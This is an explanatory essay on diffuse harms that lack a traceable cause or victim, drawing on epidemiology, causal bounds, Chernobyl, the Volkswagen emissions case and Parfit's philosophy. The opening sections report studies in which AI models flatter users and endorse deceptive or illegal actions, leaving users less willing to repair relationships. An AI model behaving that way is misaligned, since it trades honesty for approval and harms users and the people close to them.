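# Diffuse harms that cannot be traced to a decision or a victim

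## What it means for a harm to have no traceable cause and no identifiable victim

A diffuse harm is a loss spread over a large population that cannot be traced from an individual decision to an individual sufferer. Air pollution, for example, shortens lives across a city, but no doctor can link a particular patient's death to a particular car's exhaust. Diffuse harms are a subject for moral philosophy and law as much as for public health, and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) also study them, since a single AI model may now answer millions of people. Complaints, lawsuits and compensation normally start from a person who can say what happened to them and who did it, but a diffuse harm has no such person.

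Advice about quarrels is one example. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading AI models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. The 2025 preprint of the same title describes the most realistic of these experiments, in which about 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past for eight rounds with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Compared with the other group, those who got the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers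 9% higher and trusted it more.

Suppose a whole country uses such an assistant, and every reader gets an answer they like. The researchers did not test whether people act on the intentions they stated in the experiment. If they do, people will apologize somewhat less often, and some of those harmed will never have seen the assistant's answer. A sister whose brother never calls can't tell whether the assistant had anything to do with it. Her brother can't tell either, because he might have stayed stubborn anyway. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* (2026), a report on research into the emotional effects of chatbots, makes the same point about partners, friends and family, who are harmed but have no way to identify the system's influence.

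### Harm as a comparison

When we say that the sister lost something, we are comparing her life with one in which the assistant gave different advice. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) defines an event as harmful overall for a person if and only if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. If W₁ is how well someone fares given the event and W₀ is how well they would have fared without it, the event harmed them if W₀ − W₁ is above zero, and that difference is the size of the harm. W₀ is counterfactual, so nobody ever observes it for a person who went through the event.

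Comparing groups is one way around this problem. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 active ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom named productivity as their most frequent use. About half, chosen at random, gave up AI assistants for two weeks, while the others gave them up for one day. The people who abstained for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others (a regression coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03) and spent more time with people in person. Many had asked somebody nearby for help that they would otherwise have got from an AI assistant. Because random assignment made the two groups alike, the abstainers show roughly how the other participants would have fared without the assistant. The experiment gives an average of W₀ − W₁ but not each person's own difference, and no participant could have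 identified the spreadsheet formula or tidied-up email that made them lonelier.

### The two ends of attribution

Attributing a harm means linking it to a particular cause and a particular victim. Either link can be missing even when the other is obvious.

| | Identifiable victim | No identifiable victim |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifiable source** | A biased facial recognition system leads police to stop one particular innocent man. | A carmaker's test-cheating software lets diesel cars pollute more, and nobody can say which patients fell ill because of it. |
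| **No identifiable source** | Trading programs from many firms interact and share prices collapse; investors know what they lost, but no one firm caused it. | Many assistants flatter many people, and somewhat fewer quarrels end in an apology. |

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses the 2010 "flash crash" as an example of harm without a responsible party. The interaction between trading programs wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, until people stepped in and reversed the damage.

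How much of a harm's source is untraceable depends on how specific the question is. In the case of the flattering assistant, anyone can name the company that trained a given model, and perhaps the training method too, but nobody can name the answer that kept a particular sister from getting an apology. A widely spread loss counts as diffuse if either the source or the victim can't be identified, which covers every cell of the table except the top left. The bottom right is the hardest case because there is neither a claimant nor a culprit, so an inquiry has no obvious place to begin.

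A harm can lack an identifiable victim in different ways. A statistical victim is someone harmed whom nobody can tell apart from people who would have suffered anyway. If 1,000 people in a town have a lung disease and 950 would have had it in clean air, the pollution accounts for 50 excess cases, but all 1,000 patients look alike. An imperceptible share is a part of a total harm too small for the person who bears it to notice. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food, where the eater doesn't notice the amount in any one meal but the accumulation slowly damages mental health.

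A harm can also damage a property that only a group has, such as diversity. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked people to write very short stories and invent scientific hypotheses, some alone and some with an AI model, and added a set of answers written by the model on its own. They defined the diversity of a set of answers as the average of 1 − k(o, o′), where o and o′ are two answers drawn from the set and k measures how similar they are, so a single answer has no diversity of its own. If a fraction x of the population uses the model, pairs of two users make up x² of all pairs and mixed pairs 2x(1 − x), so diversity is quadratic in x while average quality is linear. In the experiment, quality generally rose with adoption and diversity generally fell, most steeply on the assumption that users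 just copy the model's text. Asked why the stars might be going out one by one, people working alone suggested an artist erasing an illusion, or aliens draining the stars of energy. The model's sample answers were all variations on drifting dark matter, though each was a good answer on its own. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes the same effect from the writer's side, with every user experiencing a gain in creativity while the pool of work narrows.

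### Harms that only look diffuse

Several kinds of harm resemble diffuse harm but have an identifiable victim. They differ from diffuse harm because they can localise, meaning that they can become visible, at the time or later, as harm to a particular person.

Delayed and hidden harms often have identifiable victims. An applicant whom a biased system rejects may never learn of the bias, but the system's records could show her name. A remote harm, such as a chemical spill that poisons a well two countries downstream, has victims who can be located. A harm that is still only a risk, such as the collapse of a badly built dam, has no victims yet, but if the dam breaks, the dead can be identified.

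A harm can be slow, cumulative and partly concealed and still have an identifiable victim. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from self-harm in 2017 after social media had shown her a great deal of material about depression and suicide. No single recommendation caused her death, but in 2022, as Help Net Security recounts, a coroner ruled that this content had contributed to it and that platform algorithms had pushed harmful material she had not requested.

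Rare harms can be mistaken for diffuse ones because both tend to come to light through large-scale statistics. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reports on research by the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto, which ran an automated search over almost 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. About one conversation in 1,300 showed a potential for distorting the user's sense of reality. The researchers did not confirm that anyone was harmed, but each flagged conversation involved a particular user, so in principle someone could ask that user whether they were. Nobody could do this for a slight drop in willingness to apologise across everyone who uses an assistant.

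### Unattributable in practice and in principle

Many harms are unattributable only in practice, because the evidence that would identify the decision or the victim is missing. A firm may have kept no logs, or medicine may have no test that distinguishes a tumour caused by exhaust fumes from any other tumour. Such a test would turn some statistical victims into identifiable ones. A harm is unattributable in principle if no possible evidence could identify the decision or the victim.

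The narrowing of ideas is the clearest candidate for that stronger label. Someone who knew every story and every writer could state the exact size of the loss and still find no writer who had suffered part of it. They could divide it up by convention, for instance by removing each story in turn and noting how the total changes, but that would measure what each story adds to the pool, not what its author lost.

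Philosophers dispute whether statistical victims are unidentifiable in principle or only in practice. If a hidden fact settles whether a particular patient would have stayed well in clean air, the obstacle is ignorance, but some philosophers doubt that there is such a fact. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that the counterfactual account of harm runs into trouble if physical processes are chancy in the way that current physics suggests. Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, goes further and holds that in most standard cases it is neither true nor untrue that the victim would otherwise have been better off. This claim gives little reason to treat diffuse harms as special, because it covers most standard cases of harm, presumably including many with an obvious victim, and people still name the victim of a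 stabbing. If Wingårdh is right, the trouble lies with the definition of harm. It seems safer to say that statistical victims cannot be identified in practice, and to leave open whether they could be in principle.

### Neighbouring ideas in law and ethics

The most cited classification of AI harms by victim comes from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), she defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three kinds by whose interest is set back. Individual harm befalls an identifiable person, such as a man whom police stop because of a facial recognition system. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, in this case the people of colour who are subject to the system. Societal harm is additional to that sum and sets back an interest that everyone shares. Even people who are never scanned, for example, have an interest in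 living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

Smuha, whose remedies come from environmental law, also explains why individuals seldom bring these harms to light. They may not know of the harm or be able to prove its cause (the knowledge gap problem), they may find it too small to justify a challenge (the threshold problem), or they may have consented in return for some personal advantage (the egocentrism problem). The egocentrism problem plainly applies to users who like being flattered, and the other two probably apply to most of them.

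Jun-E Tan, writing on a London School of Economics blog in 2023, objected that the line between collective and societal harm needs clarifying. Tan proposed picturing society as a network of people, with individual and collective harm located in the dots and societal harm in the lines between them. This fits the unmade phone call rather well, since the harm there is to a relationship.

Smuha's categories do not coincide with diffuse harm, however they are drawn. A town's 50 excess cases of lung disease are a collective harm in Smuha's terms because they are a sum of individual losses, but they are also diffuse because nobody can identify any member of the injured group. The narrowing of ideas is a societal harm, but it is also diffuse. A diffuse harm need not be wrongful, since it may result from millions of reasonable choices.

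The problem of many hands is the older literature's name for the difficulty of tracing a harm to its source. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, restates the problem for large organisations generally. On the usual criterion, a person is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened without their act or omission. People in an organisation can then say that someone else would have done the same thing, and if that excuse works for one of them it works for all, leaving nobody responsible. Thompson therefore adopts a revised criterion, on which an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present.

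This repair partly works. Thompson adds that culprits are easier to find when the outcome is described narrowly. No one person may have caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but particular people did skip the usual precautions when drilling the well. Even so, the damage can exceed the sum of individual faults. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers conclude too quickly, and mostly for reasons of method, that responsibility is missing.

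Many hands can be at work on a harm whose victim is entirely plain. The philosophical paper *Being implicated* imagines a man pinned under a beam after an earthquake. Three passers-by, unaware of each other, hear him and walk on. Two together could have lifted the beam and one alone could not, so it is true of none of them that he died because that person failed to stop. Yet there he lies, as identifiable as a victim can be. (The paper calls this a "collective harm", meaning that several people bring it about. Smuha's term concerns how many people suffer.)

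Critch and Russell sort society-wide risks from AI into six types according to who is accountable. The first, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm for which no single institution is primarily responsible. In one of their invented stories, employers screen applicants with a freely available program that predicts who is likely to be arrested within the year. Innocent people who resemble past convicts cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. Police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, and the arrests feed back into its predictions. The programmers, the employers and the police have each done something fairly ordinary. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), a review of 86 academic documents, lists unclear responsibility and difficulty in perceiving harm among the sources of large-scale risk. The review records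 what scholars have written about and does not test how likely any of it is.

### Two proposed repairs

The ordinary check on an AI assistant is the person who reads its answer and could in principle report that it did harm. Developers collect these judgments as ratings and use them in training. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, notes that nearly all such training aims to satisfy individual users and leaves effects on the population to later audits. In the case of the flattering assistant, the reader judges the answer favourably, and the sister has no chance to judge it.

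People have suggested two ways of filling the gap. The proxy fix uses a stand-in for the victim's judgment, which may be a paid rater, a reward model (a program trained to predict how people would rate an answer), a representative of those affected, or a substitute measure such as a loneliness score. The timing fix postpones the verdict until the consequences are known or have been simulated, for example by asking the brother a month later whether he and his sister are speaking. These names are working labels, not established terms, and real proposals often mix the two fixes.

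The proxy fix may fail because the stand-in sees the same pleasing answer as the reader and also finds nothing wrong with it. The timing fix may fail because waiting helps only if the harm eventually shows up somewhere. These problems may be less serious when judging a general rule or a large group rather than a single answer or person. A rater who finds no fault in a kind answer given to one brother might still object to a rule of always taking the user's side. A follow-up on ten thousand people like him might also reveal a good deal that a follow-up on him alone would not.

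## Statistical victims and the limits of individual causation

Lung cancer is a real example, on a far larger scale than the invented polluted town with its 50 excess cases. Vineis and Kriebel (2006), in *Causal models in epidemiology*, point out that nobody can attribute any individual case to that patient's smoking, but the epidemic would not have happened without cigarettes. When people stop smoking, their risk falls, and after a few years it approaches that of non-smokers.

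Researchers again lack the counterfactual outcome for each patient. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) treats it as a missing value. Other evidence occasionally makes up for its absence. A bullet in a body may match a particular gun, and an autopsy can rule out that the victim's heart failed just as the gun went off. A tumour usually carries no comparable evidence of its cause.

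### What the totals leave open

Suppose that 10,000 people take a new medicine and 110 of them develop a certain illness within ten years. A comparison group of similar people who did not take it shows that 100 would have developed the illness anyway. (Chance alone could produce so small a gap in groups of this size, so suppose that much larger studies have settled both rates.) The excess is 10 cases. It is tempting to conclude that the medicine harmed ten people, but it may also have protected some, and the excess is only the number harmed minus the number protected. The same totals fit very different stories:

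| | Harmed (ill only with the medicine) | Protected (ill only without it) | Ill either way | Well either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody protected | 10 | 0 | 100 | 9,890 |
| Some protected | 60 | 50 | 50 | 9,840 |
| As many protected as possible | 110 | 100 | 0 | 9,790 |

Every row gives 110 cases with the medicine and 100 without it, so no comparison of totals can tell the rows apart.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, put this in general form. Their "probability of necessity", PN, is the chance that someone who took the medicine and fell ill would have stayed well without it. Let p₁ be the share of people who fall ill with the exposure and p₀ the share who would fall ill without it. If the two groups are comparable and the exposure raises the risk, then

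(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is 0.011 and p₀ is 0.010, so the lower limit is 0.001/0.011, or about 9%, and the upper limit is 0.011/0.011, or 100%. Robins and Greenland had derived these limits earlier. The limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without further assumptions. Otherwise, a patient who asks whether the medicine caused her illness can learn only that the probability is between about 9% and 100%.

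The top of that range seems implausible, because the medicine would have to protect all 100 people who would otherwise have fallen ill while harming 110 others. Most pharmacologists would presumably favor something nearer the first row, but they would be relying on what they know about the medicine, because the case counts fit every row equally well.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

The range shrinks to a single figure if the exposure never protects anyone, an assumption that epidemiologists call "no prevention". PN is then 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio p₁/p₀. With a risk ratio of 1.1, PN is 9%. The assumption seems reasonable for asbestos but doubtful for a medicine, which people take for its benefits.

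Data can sometimes refute the assumption that the medicine protects no one. Suppose that half the 10,000 people are women, of whom 70 fall ill when 40 would have without the medicine. Among the men, 40 fall ill when 60 would have without it. The medicine must then have protected at least 20 men and harmed at least 30 women. The number harmed now lies between 30 and 110, and the chance that the medicine caused a given case lies between 27% and 100%. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) similarly derives narrower bounds using characteristics that a study may have recorded. Real exposures also vary in dose, and *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) covers exposures and outcomes with more than two levels.

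Dividing people into finer groups helps only up to a point. Mueller, Li and Pearl note that even an experiment on closely matched people cannot determine an individual's chance, because the counterfactual outcome is still unobserved. In a thesis, Mueller (2021) adds that the bounds on that chance are often too wide to be useful, and that arriving at a single figure often requires assumptions too strong to defend.

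The limits also depend on the two groups being comparable. When they are not, a second source of data can help, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit. In it, Mr A chooses to take a drug and dies. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 without it, which suggests only a 12.5% chance that the drug killed him. Among people who choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users, so the drug looks almost beneficial.

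Together, though, the two sets of figures prove that the drug killed Mr A. Half the population chooses not to take it, so deaths among these non-users come to 14 per 1,000 of the whole population. That is exactly the death rate in the experiment when nobody takes the drug. The people who avoid it by choice therefore account for every death that would happen without it, so nobody who chooses to take it would have died otherwise. Tian and Pearl invented these numbers, and real data will seldom give such a definite answer, but in this example the range narrows to a single value without any examination of the body.

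These methods also assume that one person's exposure does not affect another person's outcome. *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* (Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues, 2026) lists this "no interference" condition among the requirements of its method for estimating what share of all cases would disappear if nobody had the exposure. The condition fails when a brother consults a flattering assistant and, as a result, never apologizes to his sister. A study comparing users with non-users would count her as unexposed, so her loss would worsen the comparison group's outcomes and make the assistant look safer. Researchers would have to compare whole families or towns instead.

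### Why a doubled risk is the wrong test

Even if the medicine protects nobody, 9% may be too low, because an exposure can also make people ill sooner. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguished two quantities. The excess fraction is the share of exposed cases beyond the number expected without the exposure, here 10 out of 110. The etiologic fraction is the share of exposed cases in which the exposure played a causal part, even if the person would have fallen ill later anyway.

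Suppose the medicine causes 50 of the 100 people who would have fallen ill anyway to do so three years earlier. After ten years there are still 110 cases, compared with 100 without the medicine, so the excess fraction is still 9%. But the medicine contributed to 60 of the 110 cases, an etiologic fraction of 55%.

Höfler explains that courts treat an exposure as a cause if the injury would otherwise not have happened or would have happened later. A court therefore needs the etiologic fraction, which counts both kinds of case, and Höfler calls it a common fallacy to use the excess figure instead. But estimating how many cases came early requires a biological model of how the disease progresses, which researchers rarely have.

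In civil cases, a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the injury. Courts have often interpreted this as requiring that the exposure at least double the risk, since 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, exceeds 50% when RR exceeds 2. Tian and Pearl confirm that a doubled risk is enough, provided nothing else explains the difference between the exposed and unexposed groups. But a doubled risk isn't necessary, because 1 − 1/RR is only a lower limit on the probability that the exposure caused the injury. In the example just given, the risk rises by a tenth, so every patient would lose under the doubling requirement, although the medicine contributed to more than half the cases.

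The rule also produces strange results near the 50% threshold. If 190 people fell ill where 100 were expected, the excess fraction would be 47% and nobody would win a claim, even though the medicine had harmed at least 90 people. If 210 fell ill, the fraction would be 52% and all of them could win, including perhaps 100 who would have fallen ill anyway. Making the defendant liable in proportion to the risk would remove this abrupt change.

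The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark have a more basic objection. They doubt that population figures can prove anything about one plaintiff, because the figures leave out that plaintiff's own characteristics. Tian and Pearl answer that if a court insisted on every detail, the probability would always be zero or one. They read "more probable than not" as requiring a court to use the most specific features on which it has reliable data. That seems right, since people need a standard of proof only when they don't know everything. But a claim can then depend on what researchers happened to record. In the divided example above, the lower limit is 43% for a woman and zero for a man, and neither figure could have been calculated if the study had not recorded the patients' sex.

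Everyone dies eventually, so if researchers followed exposed and unexposed groups of 10,000 people each for long enough, they would find 10,000 deaths in each and no excess, however many people had died early. Counting years of life lost avoids this problem. Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, imagines pairs of perfect twins, one exposed and one not. Suppose the exposed twins in two pairs die at 60 and 65 and the unexposed twins at 70 and 80. The exposed twins lost 25 years in total, however the twins are paired. But the individual losses could be 10 and 15 years or 20 and 5, and researchers can't tell which, because real people have no such twins. Morfeld proves that researchers can estimate the total without bias if the exposure never protects anyone and the groups are comparable. They can't break the total down by age at death, or isolate the years lost to lung cancer,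 without causal assumptions that they cannot test with data.

### Attributing past effects and inferring future risk

When people ask how many will die from a nuclear accident, radiation scientists have to decide what they can honestly answer. *Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation*, the 2012 report of the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), distinguishes attributing an observed effect to a past exposure from inferring the risk that an exposure carries. Attribution requires evidence that the harm occurred, whereas inference can concern future harm and can be based on what is biologically plausible.

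Wolfgang Weiss, the Scientific Committee's chair, presented its findings to delegates, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Resolution Endorsing Scientific Committee's Intention to Conclude Assessment*. A specialist can attribute burns and other acute tissue damage in a particular patient to radiation if the dose was high enough (about one gray, the unit of absorbed dose) and other causes have been ruled out. No one can attribute a particular patient's cancer to radiation with certainty, because cancers have many causes and radiation leaves no known biological marker. A rise in cancer across a population can be attributed to radiation only if it exceeds the statistical uncertainty, and no rise reliably does at doses like those from natural background radiation.

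Weiss added that effects below 100 millisieverts, a fairly low dose, were still biologically plausible, so regulators have reason to guard against them. But the committee advised against predicting victim numbers by multiplying very low doses by very large populations. It allowed such projections for comparing public health options, provided nobody mistook them for actual cases.

"Not attributable" can easily be mistaken for "did not happen". At the same meeting, Argentina's delegate welcomed the finding that the Fukushima accident, twenty months earlier, had so far produced no health effects attributable to radiation. The low doses in the children examined were a good reason for relief, but the absence of attributable cancers offered little reassurance, because radiation-induced cancers take years to emerge and a small increase might never be detectable.

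Thyroid cancer in children was the one cancer that stood out after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. The disease is extremely rare in children, and doctors in Belarus went from seeing a few cases a year to dozens by the mid-1990s. *UN approves radiation advice*, a trade press report from World Nuclear News, calls thyroid cancer the accident's only major radiation-related health effect on the public.

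The medicine example shows why a rare disease is easier to attribute. If only one of the 10,000 people would have fallen ill without the medicine and 11 did fall ill, the excess would still be 10, but the lower limit on PN would be 10/11, or 91%. Attribution becomes harder as the children grow up and thyroid cancer becomes more common among them. In a 2018 paper, UNSCEAR counted almost 20,000 cases by 2015 among people in the affected regions who were under 18 at the time of the accident. It attributed about a quarter of them to radiation, with a range from 7% to 50%, and the rest to ageing and more thorough screening, among other things. A randomly chosen patient therefore could not show that radiation was more likely than not the cause without further evidence about dose or age.

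Other cancers never stood out in the same way. A World Health Organization expert group estimated in 2006 that radiation might eventually cause up to 4,000 fatal cancers among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people, about 100,000 of whom were expected to die of cancer from other causes. An increase of 4% is difficult to detect in a population whose smoking, drinking and medical care were changing, although the same number of deaths from a disease as rare as childhood thyroid cancer would have been obvious.

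### The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen made the test-cheating diesel cars mentioned earlier. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of fitting them with software that recognised an emissions test. The software monitored the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and switched the pollution controls fully on only when these matched a test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that help to form fine particles and ozone. Engineers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy after driving two of the cars with on-board measuring equipment.

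Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide carried the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. A judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, to 40 months in prison.

Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, estimated how many Americans the cheating killed. They calculated the excess emissions of 482,000 cars from road measurements, sales figures and a model of how far people drive. They then spread these emissions over a map, used a model of atmospheric chemistry to calculate how much extra pollution people breathed, and applied the relationship between pollution and death rates from earlier population studies. They estimated 59 early deaths from the emissions of 2008 to 2015, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 150. They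 also calculated that repairing or removing all the cars by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 more.

Chossière and colleagues (2017) applied a similar method to the 2.6 million affected cars in Germany. Their median estimate was 1,200 early deaths across Europe and 13,000 lost years of life, with about 60% of the harm occurring outside Germany.

Nobody counted these 59 deaths, and they would be too few to show up in any mortality table among the about 20 million Americans who died between 2008 and 2015. In UNSCEAR's terms, Barrett and colleagues inferred a risk rather than attributing an observed effect. Their interval is wide because every step of the estimate is uncertain, and it would be wider still if the relationship between pollution and mortality did not carry over to this case.

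Alexander and Schwandt (2022), in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, came closer to attribution because they used actual health records. The cheating cars had sold better in some parts of the United States than in others, so places with few of them could serve as a comparison group. A 10% increase in car exhaust due to the cheating raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9% and the rate of acute asthma attacks in children by 8%. This assumes that the places where the cars sold well were not changing in other relevant ways. If the assumption holds, the harm to children is about as well established as a diffuse harm can be, but nobody could attribute a particular baby's low weight to Volkswagen.

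In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US claims. About $10 billion was for buying back cars and compensating their owners, $2.7 billion for projects to reduce nitrogen oxide pollution, and $2 billion for promoting zero-emission vehicles. The settlement included no payments to people the exhaust had made ill. Unlike the owners, who could prove what they had bought, these people could not have proved that the exhaust caused their illness.

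### Whether a statistical victim has a weaker claim

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money to prolong one sick little girl's life until Christmas, but few will weep if a lack of tax revenue lets hospitals deteriorate and slightly more patients die. He suggested valuing the prevention of such statistical deaths by asking what people would pay to reduce their own risk. If the illness in the medicine example were always fatal, each of the 10,000 people would face an extra risk of one in 1,000. If each would pay $7,000 to avoid it, together they would pay $70 million to prevent ten deaths, or $7 million per "statistical life". Regulators now use figures of this kind. Barrett and colleagues put the social cost of the 59 deaths in their study at about $450 million, or roughly $7.6 million each.

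The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected, in *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000), that such accounting lets regulators accept deaths that would be an outrage if they knew the victims' names. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. It is a better measure for someone deciding whether to buy a safer car than for someone breathing a stranger's exhaust, who never agreed to the risk and should hardly have to pay to remove it.

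Not knowing who the victim is seems a poor reason to care less about them. Poisoning one bottle in a thousand is no less wrong when the poisoner doesn't know who will drink from it. The question is harder if, as suggested earlier, there may be no fact about who would have stayed well in clean air. The philosopher Caspar Hare discussed this possibility in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) and *Statistical People and Counterfactual Indeterminacy* (2015).

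Suppose a truly random draw is to pick 100 of 10,000 people to fall ill, but someone cancels it and holds a new draw that picks 110. Those 110 can't say that they would have escaped in the cancelled draw, because no fact settles whom it would have picked. They can say only that each had a 99% chance of escaping. The bottom row of the table, which seemed far-fetched, now looks about right, because if both draws had taken place, about 109 people would have been picked only in the second and about 99 only in the first. Individual causation is no guide to the wrong done here, since nearly everyone picked appears to have a strong case even though the new draw added only ten illnesses.

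Yet it would be strange to conclude that the person who held the new draw wronged nobody. All 10,000 people can be identified, and each can complain that their chance of falling ill rose from 1% to 1.1%. A raised chance may not itself harm those who stay well, but people also object to reckless drivers who miss them, and they don't seem confused in doing so.

Johann Frick built a theory on complaints of this kind in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it, and they normally compare individual complaints one at a time without adding them up. Frick argued that these complaints should be based on each person's prospects beforehand. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed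 leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection and a one in 1,000 chance of death. Frick favoured the riskier vaccine because it offers every child the better prospect, even though about 1,000 children will almost certainly die. A contractualist who looked only at outcomes would have to reject it, since death is worse than a paralysed leg, and would also have trouble permitting air travel or most other things that many people do.

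If doctors knew in advance which 1,000 children the riskier vaccine would fail, those children could reject it. Frick's view therefore gives statistical victims a weaker claim than identified ones, and critics find the consequences hard to accept. A health service that always favoured identified patients over prevention would lose more lives in the long run, and people who did not yet know whether they would need treatment or prevention might all prefer prevention. The strength of a claim would also depend on what people know. If a hidden gene determines which children will die, a cheap test would turn 1,000 weak complaints into 1,000 strong ones, giving officials a reason not to order it. A defender can answer that officials have a duty to find out what they easily can, but that duty presumably exists because the unidentified children already matter.

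Frick's view has trouble with a harm like Volkswagen's because each person's complaint is so small. Spread over some 320 million Americans, 59 deaths are an average risk of about one in five million. The people who breathed the exhaust gained nothing in return, so each had a genuine complaint, but any one of those complaints might well be outweighed by the few hundred dollars a car owner saved. Frick treated contractualism as only part of morality and let the total number of lives at stake count too. Otherwise, spreading the risk of the same 59 deaths over more people would make the software easier to justify to each of them.

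## Whether an act that makes no noticeable difference can be wrong

The estimate of 59 American deaths from Volkswagen's software covers 482,000 cars, or roughly one death for every 8,000. An owner who knew about the software and kept driving could have argued that one car made no difference to anyone's health. Philosophers have debated this defence for decades, mostly using invented cases simpler than air pollution.

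### The no-difference argument

The defence has three steps:

1. An act is wrong because of its effects only if it makes somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. No single contribution makes anybody noticeably worse off.
3. So no single contribution is wrong because of its effects, even if all the contributions together do grave harm.

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, discusses a version of this under the name "the inefficacy argument". If it holds, nobody has a climate-related reason to leave the car at home. The first step is about being worse off and the second is about being *noticeably* worse off, so the argument also needs the assumption that a loss nobody notices doesn't make anyone worse off.

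The problem is most awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone. Kagan (2011) points out in *Do I Make a Difference?* that the results of everyone's acting are bad, yet consequentialism still seems unable to condemn anyone, so it appears to fail by its own standards. Consequentialists can't reply that the results really are better, as they can when critics make the usual complaint that consequentialism permits terrible acts, such as killing one person to save five.

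The philosopher Jonathan Glover published the best-known case in 1975, and Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells it. A hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred tribesmen are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one man's meal. A week later the bandits return with moral qualms, but they notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans and that nobody would miss a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and the villagers go just as hungry as before.

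Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, turned this into the case of the harmless torturers. At first, each of a thousand torturers turns a dial a thousand times on a machine attached to a different victim. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but together the turns cause agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the dial once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

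Hardly anyone accepts that the second raid was innocent. One explanation is that each bandit steals and each torturer assaults someone, whatever difference each makes. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, agrees that joining in a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same otherwise. But this explanation helps little with driving or heating a home, which don't obviously violate anyone's rights.

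### Judging acts as part of a set

Parfit rejected the first step of the argument. Suppose that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and that either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither X nor Y made him worse off, given what the other did, yet both plainly acted wrongly. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

Parfit then limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, the set could include Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the death, because the man would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. The limit seems right. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking a fatal, agonising poison, and Y then kills him painlessly as an unavoidable side effect of saving somebody else. Y would not have killed him if X had not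 poisoned him, so X alone makes up the group and Y has done nothing wrong.

Sometimes there is no single smallest group. Parfit imagined five people standing on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred miners, when any four would have been heavy enough, and he admitted that his rule needed an addition. The torturers are a harder case, because if a thousand presses cause agony, 990 presumably do too, and nobody can say how many torturers would have to stop to spare the victims. Kagan also points out that a group's duty doesn't determine what each member should do. If the other 999 torturers will press their buttons regardless, the last one acts wrongly under Parfit's rule by joining in, but the rule doesn't explain what his victims would gain if he refused.

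A simpler idea is to divide the total harm by the number of people who caused it. Parfit showed that this gives wrong answers. Suppose four people can save 100 lives by going to a platform, and a fifth can either join them or save ten other people alone. If he joins them, his share is 20 of the 100 lives. Twenty is more than ten, so under this rule he should go to the platform, even though the four don't need him and the ten other people will die.

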